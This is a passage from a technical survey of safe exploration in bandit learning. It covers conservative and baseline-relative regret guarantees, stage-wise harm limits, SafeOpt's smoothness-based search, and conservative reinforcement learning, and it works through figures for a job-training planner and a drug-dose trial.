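The planner gives up protection between the checks. In the joke test, the checkpoint algorithm's total fell below the every-round floor early on. If the planner used the first 100 rounds on programmes that yield nothing, the total would be 45 below that floor, and 100 groups of trainees would have got nothing from their training. The planner also has to know when the checks will come, or at least the shortest possible time between them. If a check could come at any moment, the learner has to meet the floor in every round and loses the advantage of being checked only occasionally.

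A learner can also reduce regret by learning something during the baseline rounds. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that shows people two options at a time and sees only which one they prefer, the kind of feedback developers use to fine-tune language models. Comparing the baseline with itself would give no information, so when their algorithm for the simpler, linear case has to play safe, it pairs the baseline with a promising option it still knows little about. The constraint allows this by counting only the better option in each pair, so people may still see a poor one.

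### How far the figures can be trusted

The figures in the table are a much better guide to how the extra regret changes with α than to its size. Keeping the 4 from step 3 would divide the extra regret by four, to about 17 at α = 0.1 and 240 at α = 0.01. At α = 0.001, the planner would still need about 25,000 baseline rounds, which is more than the whole horizon.

The constants in the proofs are much further apart than that. For a bandit with K options, Yang and colleagues prove only that C is at least √(K − 1)/27, which for the planner is about 0.07 instead of √5. With that value, the extra regret they prove unavoidable at α = 0.1 is less than 0.1. Wu and colleagues' guarantee for Conservative UCB allows extra regret of more than 5,000. The theory establishes only that the true worst case lies between these two figures.

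The planner's problem is also easier than the worst case. At α = 0.1, a planner who knew the exact budget could try all four alternatives equally often with almost no added regret. At α = 0.01, the floor rises by 0.495 a round, and an average trial earns 0.045 less than that, so each trial takes nine baseline rounds to make up. Fifty trials of each alternative would therefore need 1,800 baseline rounds and add 180 to the regret, which is not negligible but is much less than the 950 in the table.

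Worst-case bounds are also a poor guide to which algorithm to use. Garcelon and colleagues simulated 70 problems with ten options each, and their version of Conservative UCB cut regret by more than half on every problem, although its worst-case bound is of no better order than the original's. Most of the gain came from estimating past performance from the rewards received.

All of this assumes that each option's mean reward stays the same. Wu and colleagues also considered alternatives whose rewards can change in any way from round to round, while the baseline's reward stays fixed. The best regret bound they could prove for that case has a larger extra term, of order K/(αμ0)². For the planner at α = 0.1, this term is 2,000 instead of 100. They don't know whether a better algorithm or a better proof could reduce it.

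Deb and colleagues measured the extra regret in their setting over 10,000 rounds and 50 simulated problems per configuration. With 50 options and α = 0.05, the cautious learner had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained learner, which spent roughly its first 100 rounds below the floor. With 40 options, α = 0.02 and a more complicated pattern of preferences, the ratio was 2.69, and the unconstrained learner spent roughly its first 190 rounds below the floor. The cautious learner met the constraint throughout in both configurations. Always showing the baseline produced 3.5 times as much regret as cautious learning in the first configuration and 2.5 times as much in the second.

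In the more complicated setting, the extra regret disappeared when α was at least 0.05 or there were only ten options. Deb and colleagues had tuned the algorithms beyond what their proofs cover, so the evidence that these runs were safe comes only from the simulations. Their proven bound on the extra regret doesn't grow with the horizon, but nobody has yet found a lower bound for this kind of feedback, so we don't know how much of the extra regret is unavoidable.

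## Losing almost nothing against the baseline

The conservative constraint permits a loss that keeps growing, but good algorithms lose much less than that. Conservative UCB falls behind the baseline while it tries the poor programmes, then overtakes it after finding the programme with a mean of 0.6. But if the current programme is already the best, the learner can't recover what it lost in the early trials. Even a learner with low regret could then fall behind the baseline by an amount that keeps growing, on the order of √T.

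An additive baseline guarantee caps this loss. It requires that, for every horizon T,

expected value of (baseline's total reward − learner's total reward) ≤ C,

where C is a fixed number or, in looser versions, grows like a power of log T. A planner could satisfy this by never leaving the baseline, so the question is whether a learner can satisfy it and still keep its regret against every option near √T.

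Under the additive guarantee, playing the baseline doesn't make room for later experiments, because each baseline round yields exactly the reward the guarantee requires. Only the allowance C and gains the learner has already made over the baseline can cover losses from experiments.

### When the learner sees every outcome

An investor who holds one fund can look up how all the other funds did that day, and so can learn about them without holding them. Even-Dar, Mansour and colleagues (2008) proved that a learner with this kind of feedback, called full information, can keep its regret against the best option within a logarithmic factor of √T while losing only a constant amount against any fixed baseline.

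The method, which goes back to Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2007), in *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average*, is to depart from the baseline more boldly as the options' results diverge. One version, Phased Aggression, is the basis of all the later algorithms in this section:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm runs in the background. R is the most it can fall behind the best option.
2. In each round, the learner follows the background algorithm with probability w and the baseline otherwise. At the start, w is 1/R.
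3. When the baseline has fallen more than 2R behind the best option, the learner doubles w, restarts the background algorithm and begins a new phase.

Suppose R is 128, which is about √(T·log K) for the planner's five programmes and 10,000 rounds. In the first phase, the background algorithm can lose at most 128 against the baseline. The learner follows it one time in 128, so the learner's expected loss is at most 1. If the phase ends, the baseline is more than 256 behind the best option and the background algorithm is at most 128 behind that option, so the background algorithm is at least 128 ahead of the baseline. The learner has therefore gained at least 1.

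In the second phase, the learner can lose at most 2, and gains at least 2 if the phase ends. By the eighth phase, when w reaches 1, the learner has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127, and can lose at most 128 in that phase. Whenever the run stops, the net expected loss is at most 1.

The regret is slightly more than √T, and some excess is unavoidable. Hu and colleagues cite another theorem by Even-Dar and colleagues, which shows that a learner with regret of order exactly √T must, in the worst case, lose order √T against the plain average of the options.

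### When it sees only its own choice

The planner can't look up how a group of trainees would have done in a different programme. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* proves that, in this setting, a learner whose worst-case regret against one option is B must have worst-case regret of at least order KT/B against some other option. Lattimore describes the result as "elegant, but disappointing". The frontier in the title is the set of guarantees that a learner can't improve for one option without weakening for another.

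If we ignore constants, the planner can have a regret of 224 against each of the five programmes. Cutting the regret against the baseline to 22 raises the regret against some other programme to about 2,200, which is worse than never experimenting. If B stays constant as the horizon T grows, the regret against another option grows in proportion to T.

This is because the learner can't test for small differences without losing more than it is allowed to. Suppose an alternative is either better or worse than the baseline by ε. Finding out which takes about 1/ε² trials, and if the alternative is worse, each trial loses ε, for a total loss of about 1/ε. A learner that may lose only B can therefore detect a difference only if it is larger than about 1/B. It may miss a smaller advantage, and so forgo up to T/B over the whole run. More alternatives make this worse, because the same allowance has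 to cover trials of all of them. With an allowance of 10, the planner could lose 2.5 on each of the four alternatives, enough to detect an advantage of about 0.4. The good programme is only 0.1 better than the baseline, so the planner might never find it, however long the horizon.

Letting the allowance grow slowly doesn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues prove that if the baseline is a single option and the loss against it grows only like log T, the regret can be as high as order T/log T. If the loss equals the natural logarithm of T, their constants give a lower bound on regret of about 220 after a million rounds, which is less than √T (1,000), and about 146,000 after a billion rounds, when √T is about 32,000.

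### A baseline that already uses every option

These impossibility results concern a baseline that always makes the same choice. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) found that they no longer apply if the baseline chooses at random and picks every option with probability at least δ, called the coverage. The paper's learner has an expected loss of at most 1 against such a baseline, and its regret grows like √T.

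Suppose the planner currently puts 96% of groups in the standard programme and randomly assigns 1% to each of the four alternatives. Continuing this practice for 10,000 rounds yields about 100 trials of each alternative. The planner loses nothing against the baseline by running these trials, because they are part of it.

The learner uses them through importance weighting, which divides each observed result by the probability of having chosen that option. If the planner uses a programme one time in 100, each result from it counts a hundredfold, to make up for the 99 rounds in which the planner didn't see one. The estimates are right on average but noisy when δ is small. Phased Aggression then works much as it does under full information, with estimated results in place of observed ones and a larger R.

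Keeping the loss against the baseline constant raises the worst-case regret to order √(T/δ). About δT free trials can reveal differences down to about 1/√(δT). The learner may miss a smaller difference in every one of the T rounds, for a total loss of up to T/√(δT) = √(T/δ). Müller and colleagues proved that no algorithm with a constant loss against the baseline can do better in the worst case, apart from lower-order terms. Their own algorithm had a worse bound, of order √T/δ, except when each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) closed the gap up to logarithmic factors in *Prudent-Banker*.

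A coverage of δ = 0.01 multiplies the √T term by 10, compared with 100 in the earlier bound. After 10,000 rounds, √(T/δ) is 1,000, about the same as the loss from never experimenting, so the bound guarantees the planner no improvement at that horizon. After a million rounds, it is 10,000, compared with a loss of 100,000 from never experimenting. If the baseline used all five programmes equally often, δ would be 0.2 and √(T/δ) after 10,000 rounds would be 224, the same as the ordinary regret.

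Müller and colleagues tested their algorithm on a three-card version of poker. An equilibrium strategy for this game never loses on average, but it may fail to profit from a weak opponent. Over 1,000 rounds against an opponent who bluffed whenever holding a jack, the equilibrium strategy won nothing, and an ordinary learning algorithm lost money before it started winning. The new algorithm stayed close to the equilibrium strategy at first, then won at about the same rate as the ordinary algorithm, without the early loss.

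### When outcomes arrive late

Phased Aggression increases w when the evidence shows that the baseline is falling behind. That evidence can mislead if results take time to arrive. The planner might see good results from the groups that have finished an alternative programme and start using it more, while the groups still enrolled are doing badly. Hu and colleagues call losses that have occurred but not yet been observed a "hidden debt".

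Their algorithm, Prudent-Banker, therefore requires stronger evidence before it increases w. The extra margin is of order √D/δ, where D is the total delay of all results, summed over rounds. This is enough to cover the worst case for the results that haven't arrived. Since D isn't known in advance, the algorithm starts with a low estimate. Each time the delays exceed the estimate, it raises the estimate and goes back to following the baseline almost all the time.

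The expected loss against the baseline then grows at most like log D, and the regret is of order √(T/δ) + √(D/δ), up to logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that, for some patterns of delay, any learner whose loss against the baseline is at most log D has a regret of at least order √(D/δ).

If every result takes 100 rounds to arrive, D is about 100T and the delay term is ten times the other term. For the planner with δ = 0.01, the delay term is 10,000 after 10,000 rounds, which is more than the planner could possibly lose. After a million rounds it is 100,000, the same as the loss from never experimenting. The planner would need well over a million rounds before the guaranteed limit on its loss fell below that.

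In simulations with 100 options and 50,000 rounds, Prudent-Banker's loss against the baseline stayed bounded with and without delays. When results arrived immediately, w rose to 1 and stayed there. With delays, w kept dropping back, so the learner spent more time close to the baseline.

### When the learner doesn't know the horizon

Phased Aggression needs a value for R, which normally depends on the horizon. A value large enough for the worst case also makes the learner too slow in easy problems. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) avoids both difficulties in the full-information setting. Its algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, starts with R = 2. When the background algorithm's observed regret exceeds R, COMPASS-Hedge at least doubles R and resets w to a small value.

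The loss against the baseline grows at most like log² T, and the baseline can be anything, including a single option. If rewards come from a fixed distribution and one option is clearly best, the regret also grows only like log² T. In harder cases, regret is guaranteed to stay near √T provided that the learner's past choices affect expected rewards only weakly, by a total of order √n over any n rounds.

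In a test on daily prices from the S&P 500 between 2015 and 2024, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to a fund that tracks the whole market and also kept up with Nvidia, the best single share in hindsight. Two standard algorithms fell well behind both. But historical prices can't react to the learner's trades, so the test doesn't show how the algorithm would do in a market that does.

DUET, the algorithm in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, adapts R in a similar way when the learner sees only the results of its own choices. It also handles options made up of parts if the learner sees how each part performed. The baseline then needs to include every part, but not every combination of parts. Suppose each training programme consists of two out of three modules, and half the groups currently take modules 1 and 2 while the other half take modules 2 and 3. The planner can then estimate the value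 of combining modules 1 and 3 without trying it. This works only if a programme's result is the sum of its modules' results, so that no module does better or worse because of the one taught alongside it.

For the planner with δ = 0.01, Hu and colleagues' bound caps the expected loss against the baseline at 48 after 10,000 rounds and 62 after a million. From round 840 onwards, this cap is no higher than the loss the 10% rule permits. The guarantee on learning is much weaker. The regret bound multiplies √(T/δ) by the cube of a logarithmic factor, and that factor is already 24 at 10,000 rounds. Even with the unspecified constant set to 1, the regret bound exceeds the total available reward until the horizon passes a trillion rounds.

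| Method | What the learner sees | What the baseline must use | Expected loss against the baseline | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and colleagues | Every option's result | Any option or mix | Constant | Known horizon |
| Müller and colleagues | Its own choice | Every option | At most 1 | Known horizon |
| COMPASS-Hedge | Every option's result | Any option or mix | Order log² T | Near-√T regret requires that rewards react only weakly to past choices |
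| Prudent-Banker | Its own choice, perhaps late | Every option | Order log D, or constant without delays | Known horizon; rewards and delays don't react to the learner |
| DUET | Each part of its own choice | Every part | Order log T | Rewards may react to past choices and to the current probabilities, but not to the current draw |

A single unlucky run could still lose much more than these expected figures.

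### When an adversary sets the rewards

These baseline guarantees hold however an option's mean reward changes, because their proofs allow an adversary to choose the rewards. The conservative constraint can also be met under such changes, but the extra term in Wu and colleagues' bound is then larger, K/(αμ0)² instead of K/(αμ0).

Their algorithm runs a standard method for adversarial rewards whenever the reward already earned would meet the floor even if the next trial earned nothing. Otherwise it plays the baseline, whose reward they assume to be fixed and known. The constraint therefore holds in every round of every run. The extra regret comes from the rounds in which the learner has to play the baseline. The standard method may fall about √(Kt) behind by round t, while the slack in the constraint grows by αμ0 a round. The slack exceeds the possible shortfall after about K/(αμ0)² rounds,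 and until then the learner may have to return to the baseline.

With fixed means, a poor baseline adds more regret per round but is easier to improve on. An adversary can remove that offset by making the alternatives do badly while the learner tries them and well when it plays the baseline, so each baseline round may add as much as 1 to the regret. At α = 0.01, the planner's extra term would be 200,000. Whether a learner can avoid the larger penalty still appears to be an open question.

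### Where the variation comes from

When a planner sees only the results of the chosen programme, being cautious while losing almost nothing depends on variation already present in current practice. A planner who runs a single programme can't get the same benefit by starting a lottery. The additive guarantee would still hold, but only relative to the lottery, which is a worse baseline than the standard programme. The mix of 96% standard programme and 1% of each alternative has a mean of 0.498, compared with 0.5 for the standard programme alone. A learner that matches the mix could therefore be 20 behind the old practice after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 behind after a million. If the alternatives turned out to be worthless, those figures would be 200 and 20,000.

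Coverage also excludes options that the baseline never uses. Müller and colleagues suggest running their algorithm only on the others. The loss against the baseline stays constant, but the learner is then measured only against the best option already in use. DUET can also assess new combinations of familiar parts. But a programme with an entirely new module has no coverage, so the planner can't try it under these guarantees without using up some of the allowance.

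The variation must also be random, with probabilities the learner knows, as it is in these models' baseline. Variation in real policy often arises because towns or colleges choose what suits them. If a college picked an alternative programme because its trainees were likely to do well in it, the results would overstate how well the programme would work elsewhere. A planner could replace those choices with a lottery that kept each programme's share the same, but the lottery might do worse than the colleges' own choices. The guarantee would then limit the learner's losses only relative to the lottery.

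## Limits that must hold in every round

The guarantees so far all limit a running total, so good rounds can make up for bad ones. A stage-wise constraint applies to each round on its own. In its most common form, it requires that

c(t) ≤ τ for every round t,

where c(t) is the expected harm of the learner's choice in round t and τ is the limit.

Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) point out in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* that a limit on the total across rounds lets a learner use the slack from safe rounds to make aggressive choices later, which is inappropriate when every round has to be safe.

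*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) uses the version with a floor on reward and sets the floor slightly below the baseline's expected reward. In each round, the learner can give up at most the difference in expected reward to explore, and it can't carry any unused part into later rounds. For the planner with the job-training programmes and α = 0.1, the difference is 0.05 a round.

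Under the conservative constraint, the planner saves this amount for nine rounds and then gives one whole group an untested programme. A stage-wise floor forces the planner to spread the trial out. Untested material might be worth nothing, so it can make up at most a tenth of each group's course. Its effect on the results is then small compared with the noise, and measuring its value to the same precision takes ten times as many rounds as it would with a full trial every tenth round. Spreading the trial out also works only if a blended course yields the weighted average of its parts.

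### What the limit can still average over

A limit on expected harm can hold in every round and still allow a lot of harm in some of them. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020), the learner chooses by lottery, and the limit applies to the expected harm before the draw. Suppose the planner measures harm as the share of trainees who end up earning less than before, and sets a limit of 0.2. The current programme has a harm of 0.1, and a new one has a reward of 0.6 and a harm of 0.3. The planner can give each group the new programme with probability one half, and otherwise the current one. The expected harm before each draw is then 0.2, which meets the limit, but about half the groups get a programme that exceeds it. Such a lottery is sometimes the best permitted policy, and the learner may keep using it forever.

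The limit may also apply to the average risk across different kinds of people. If a drug carries a risk of 0.05 for half the patients and 0.35 for the other half, it meets an average limit of 0.2 even though half the patients face a higher risk. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) applies the limit separately to each patient's characteristics, so low risk for one patient can't offset high risk for another.

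Some models relax the limit further and let the learner exceed it for a while. In *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025) call a constraint hard if it must hold in every round with high probability, and soft if the learner may break it as long as the total excess grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Their algorithm for soft constraints keeps the total excess to order √(KT). For the planner, that is about 224 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.022 a round, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rounds below the limit don't reduce this total.

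The algorithm in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) brings its total excess back to zero, but only because later rounds below the limit offset earlier ones above it. This offsetting does not help the people harmed in the early rounds. The number of rounds needed to return to zero is proportional to 1/m⁴, where m is the margin by which some available policy meets the limit, so halving the margin makes the wait 16 times as long.

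The advantage of a soft constraint is that the learner doesn't need to know a safe option in advance. Gangrade and Saligrama cite a lower bound showing that without a known safe option, either the regret or the total excess must grow at least as fast as √T.

### Starting from a safe dose

Algorithms for hard constraints mostly work in the same way:

1. The learner starts with at least one option that it knows to be safe.
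2. After each result, it calculates the highest plausible harm of every option.
3. It treats an option as safe only if that highest plausible harm is within the limit.
4. Among the options it treats as safe, it chooses the one with the highest plausible reward.

As results come in, the intervals narrow and more options pass the test.

For example, in a drug-trial model from *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026), a patient's harm is the dose multiplied by the sum of an unknown slope and some noise. Suppose the dose can range from 0 to 1, the limit on expected harm is 0.3, and the doctor knows only that the slope is at most 1. The first dose can then be no higher than 0.3. Suppose also that the true slope is 0.5, which makes the highest permitted dose 0.6, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. After n patients, the typical error in the estimated slope is 0.5/√n. To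 set the next dose, the doctor divides 0.3 by the estimate plus two typical errors. If the estimate happens to equal the true slope each time, the dose rises as follows.

| Patients treated | Highest plausible slope | Highest dose the doctor can treat as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2,500 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

If a larger dose always works better, the best permitted dose is 0.6, exactly at the limit. The doctor approaches this dose but never reaches it. If the drug comes only in doses up to 0.5, the best dose has an expected harm of 0.25, inside the limit, and the doctor can use it after 100 patients.

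### When the best option lies at the limit

The same difference appears in the linear model, where a weighted sum of features determines each option's reward. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, consider a learner that observes its losses but not the harm. It learns the weights from its losses, then uses a known formula to calculate each option's harm from those weights. Their algorithm first chooses at random among options that are safe for every possible set of weights, then switches to the optimistic rule in step 4.

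If the best permitted option lies inside the limit by a known distance, the random phase needs only about log T rounds and the regret is at most of order √T·log T. The length of the phase is proportional to one over the square of that distance. If the distance is zero or unknown, the regret bound rises to order T^(2/3)·log T. A random phase of n rounds adds about n to the regret and leaves an error of about 1/√n in the learner's estimate of where the limit lies. Over the remaining rounds, that error can add as much as about T/√n to the regret. The sum of n and T/√n is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

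In simulations, a version that estimated the distance as it ran came close to the lower regret. Amani and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could improve on the slower rate. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* reports that a simple change to one of its algorithms gives regret of order √T·log T in the setting Amani and colleagues studied. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a rate of order √T when the learner measures harm directly, even if the best policy lies exactly at the limit, though the rate is multiplied by a factor that depends on the safety margin.

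A floor on reward is easier to handle than a limit on a separate harm. The floor is below the baseline and the best option is at least as good as the baseline, so the best option always clears the floor by a margin. The planner's best programme has a mean of 0.6 and the floor is 0.45, so the planner can be sure the programme is safe once the uncertainty about it falls below 0.15. Under a limit on harm, the most rewarding option may be forbidden or only just allowed.

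Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm uses this extra room to blend a known safe option with a random one, which lets it learn about the weights. It chooses the option that looks best whenever a pessimistic estimate of that option's reward is above the floor. Its expected regret is at most of order √T·log T. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* gets a similar rate with far fewer cautious rounds, of order log T compared with √T in Khezeli and Bitar's analysis.

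### What a thin safety margin costs

The safety margin is the distance between the known safe option's harm and the limit. For the planner, it is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The margin determines how much the planner can experiment at the start. An untested programme might harm every trainee, so the planner has to allow for a harm of 1. In a lottery between the untested programme and the current one, the untested one can have a probability of at most 1/9, since 1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the current programme's harm were 0.19, the margin would be 0.01 and the highest allowed probability would be 1/81.

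Pacchiano and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(KT) divided by the safety margin. If the learner cannot show that the best policy is safe, it can use that policy only in a mixture with the safe option. The algorithm widens its optimistic estimates of reward by a factor of 1 + 2/margin so that it keeps trying such mixtures. In their simulation, which had four options and a safe option with no harm, regret rose as they lowered the limit, but the algorithm still met the constraint.

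They also proved that no algorithm can have regret below the order of √(KT) or 1/margin², whichever is larger. This left open whether a thin margin must multiply the part of the regret that grows with √T. Genalti and colleagues showed that it must. In their setting, an adversary chooses the rewards, while each option's harms come from a fixed distribution. They restrict the adversary to rewards because earlier work had shown that, if it also chose the harms, no algorithm could keep both regret and total excess growing more slowly than T. For a hard constraint, they proved that the worst-case regret is at least of order

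(Δ/ρ)·√T + √(ωT).

Here ρ is the safety margin, Δ is how far the known safe strategy typically falls short of the best permitted one in each round, and ω is the best permitted strategy's average loss per round, with 0 being perfect. The right-hand term is the regret of an ordinary bandit problem, and the left-hand term is the extra regret from the safety requirement.

The proof uses two situations that the learner can't reliably tell apart within T rounds. In one, the attractive options are exactly at the limit and the learner could always use them. In the other, they exceed the limit by ε = 1/(6√T). To be safe in both, the learner must give the known safe strategy a weight of at least ε/(ε + ρ) in every round. The weight needed to cancel the excess is small when the safe strategy's margin below the limit, ρ, is wide, and grows as the margin shrinks.

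The table works this out for 10,000 rounds and Δ = 0.1, with the limit on harm at 0.2.

| Safety margin | Highest starting probability for an untested programme | Weight the learner must keep on the safe strategy | Total reward lost to this precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 0.05 | 1/17 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 0.01 | 1/81 | 14% | 143 |

The theorem's constants are smaller, so its regret bound is lower than the last column shows. If the safe strategy is as good as the best permitted one, Δ is zero and the safety requirement adds no regret.

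Genalti and colleagues' algorithm has the best possible dependence on Δ and ω. But its bound divides the ordinary term by ρ, which they suspect a better analysis could avoid. Their proof also includes a term of order K/ρ⁶. At a margin of 0.1, that term is 5 million before constants, so the bound is uninformative for a planner with 10,000 rounds.

Gangrade and Saligrama get a similar dependence on the margin in the linear model with a simpler algorithm. It uses Thompson sampling, which means adding random noise to the current estimates and choosing whatever would be best if the altered estimates were true. The algorithm then moves that choice towards the known safe option until even a pessimistic estimate of its harm is within the limit. With high probability it never breaks the constraint, and its regret is at most of order

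(1 + Δ/ρ)·√(d³T),

where d is the number of features. With Δ = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 2 at a margin of 0.1 and 11 at a margin of 0.01. Many earlier algorithms with hard constraints had to solve much harder optimisation problems in each round. Moving part of the way towards the safe option requires a continuous range of options, as with doses.

A planner whose current programme already does nearly as much harm as the limit allows therefore has little room to experiment. A less harmful starting programme would help, even if its reward were lower. For example, switching to one with a harm of 0.05 and a reward that fell short of the best by 0.12 instead of 0.1 would lower the ratio Δ/ρ from 1 to 0.8.

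### Better options that the learner can't reach

Even if a curve isn't a straight line, a learner that knows it is smooth can use nearby results to infer whether an option is safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method for this called SafeOpt. Every option SafeOpt tries must have a value above a set floor. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown curve, gives an estimate and a confidence interval for each option, and the intervals are narrowest near options the learner has already tried.

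The smoothness rule, as *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses it, sets a maximum rate of change L. An untried option counts as safe if some safe option satisfies

value of the safe option − L × distance between the two ≥ floor,

with an allowance for measurement error. SafeOpt looks among the safe options for those that might be the best and those that might reveal further safe options. It then tries the most uncertain of these. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

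Suppose the planner's current course lasts 10 weeks and has a mean outcome of 0.5, and the floor is 0.45. The planner knows that an extra week never changes the mean outcome by more than 0.01. If we ignore measurement error, the planner can safely try any course up to 15 weeks long. If a 15-week course yields 0.48, courses of up to 18 weeks are safe. If an 18-week course yields 0.46, a 19-week course is safe too. If that yields 0.455, the planner can't be sure that another week is safe and stops there.

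Now suppose outcomes dip to 0.43 at 22 weeks and then rise to 0.6 at 40 weeks, perhaps because a 40-week course leads to a recognised qualification. SafeOpt would never find the 40-week course. More data on short courses wouldn't help, because results from short courses are consistent with a 40-week course that fails badly. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* proves that the learner eventually comes close to the best option within the safely reachable set, and that it can't leave the set it could reach with perfect measurements. Under the conservative constraint, the planner could save enough budget in nine rounds to try the 40-week course directly.

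*GoSafe* (2021) extends a robot's search by trying settings outside the current safe set and stopping trials that approach danger. This helps only if the danger can be detected before harm occurs. The method is still guaranteed to find the best option overall only if that option is in the safely reachable set. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023) notes that methods based on Gaussian processes usually assume that the best option lies strictly inside the limit.

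This also affects how to read a regret bound. In the linear model, regret is measured against the best permitted option anywhere, because results from one option provide information about all the others. SafeOpt is only guaranteed to approach the best option it can safely reach, so it can meet its guarantee and still earn 0.5 forever, even if a permitted option it cannot safely reach would earn 0.6.

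### When the assumptions are false

Without a safe starting option, the first choice may exceed the limit, and no algorithm can prevent that. Underestimating the starting option's harm is also dangerous. If the planner thinks the current programme's harm is 0.1 but it is actually 0.18, the lottery that gives an untested programme a probability of 1/9 could have an expected harm of 0.27. When the safe option's harm is unknown, Pacchiano and colleagues use that option alone until they can estimate well how far its harm is below the limit, but the option still has to be safe. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's dose model, a dose of zero is always safe because harm is proportional to the dose. The planner may have no such option, since closing the programme could also leave people poorer.

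The learner must also measure or calculate the harm. If the planner records earnings but not health, a programme that raises earnings and damages health will look safe, and more data will only make the planner more confident in it. Amani and colleagues' learner can make a similar error because it never observes the harm. If the formula linking harm to losses is wrong, the learner can choose unsafe options in every round without any result revealing the mistake.

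SafeOpt's smoothness assumption fails if outcomes change abruptly at some threshold. Suppose trainees lose their unemployment benefit once a course lasts more than 12 weeks, and the mean outcome drops from 0.49 to 0.3. The planner's step from 10 to 15 weeks would take the mean outcome below the floor, and the planner could not have predicted this from the earlier results. A larger L guards against this but slows the search. With L = 0.1, the planner could extend the course by only half a week.

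*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removes the need to specify L and relies on the Gaussian process's confidence intervals instead. Safety then depends on whether the Gaussian process fits the real curve. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that this kind of approach also gives up guarantees about how much of the safe region the learner will explore.

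Finally, the confidence intervals depend on a known bound on the noise. Suppose the doctor in the drug trial believes the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but it is really 1. After 25 patients, the typical error in the estimated slope is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The chance that the doctor's highest plausible slope is below the true slope rises from about one in 44 to about one in six, and when this happens the doctor may give a dose above 0.6.

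Even with a correct noise bound, a limit on expected harm doesn't protect each patient. At a dose of 0.6, the expected harm is exactly 0.3, so if the noise is symmetric, half the patients suffer more than that. Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore require each patient's actual harm to stay within the limit with a chosen probability. With a probability of 95%, their formula gives a highest dose of

0.3/(0.5 + 0.5·√(2·log 20)) ≈ 0.17,

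even when the doctor knows the slope. In their experiments, this kind of limit led to far fewer violations than a limit on expected harm.

Their formula assumes that very large deviations are extremely unlikely. Suppose instead that one patient in 1,000 has a reaction that adds 200 to the harm score, whatever the dose. This raises the expected harm by 0.2, so a dose of 0.5 has an expected harm of 0.45 instead of 0.25. But there is a 90% chance that none of the first 100 patients has the reaction, in which case the doctor would treat 0.5 as a safe dose.

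## When an action changes what is possible next

In the drug trial, one patient's dose has no effect on the next patient, but in training programmes, what the planner does with one group can change the colleges that teach the next. Suppose one round of the programme with a mean of 0.6 leads some teachers to leave, and the colleges need ten rounds to replace them. During those ten rounds, the current programme yields 0.3 instead of 0.5.

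With α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.45 a round. A planner who treated this as a bandit problem and knew that the new programme yielded 0.6 would think the trial safe at any time, since it adds 0.15 to the exploration budget. But each of the next ten rounds subtracts 0.15, even though the planner returns to the baseline immediately after the trial. Overall, the trial reduces the budget by 1.35, which takes 27 ordinary baseline rounds to rebuild.

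So playing the baseline for a round can now add to the budget or reduce it, depending on the state of the colleges. The floor still depends on what the baseline would have earned if the planner had always followed it.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to analyse the conservative constraint in an MDP. They point out that an action can be safe in the current round but lead to states from which the learner can't meet the constraint.

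### Four ways to compare a learner with its baseline

Every version that Garcelon and colleagues consider requires the learner's total to stay above (1 − α) times the baseline's total at every moment. The versions differ in how they measure the two totals.

One possibility is to score each policy by its long-run average reward per round and add up the scores of the policies the learner has used. The current programme's long-run average is 0.5 whatever state the colleges are in, because they eventually recover. The ten rounds after the trial would therefore count as 5, although they yield 3. A learner could satisfy this version and still do badly for a long time.

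Comparing the rewards actually received would avoid this, but no learner can guarantee that those rewards will satisfy the constraint. Suppose each round either succeeds or fails, and the planner runs the best programme from the start. In the first round, that programme fails with probability 0.4 and the baseline would have succeeded with probability 0.5, so even the best programme violates the constraint one time in five. Allowing for luck would require extra slack of order √t after t rounds, so the constraint would become looser over time.

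Defining the learner's total as its expected reward over all the runs it might have had would remove the effect of luck and correctly include the effect of its actions on later states. But a learner experiences only one run, so it can't check whether it is meeting this version of the constraint. It could build a model of the MDP and simulate its own behaviour many times, but the error in the estimated total would grow with the length of the run.

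Garcelon and colleagues therefore treat the policies the learner has used as a fixed schedule and ask what that schedule would earn on average if someone followed it from the original starting state. This average is the closest equivalent of the bandit constraint, and the learner can estimate it from its data.

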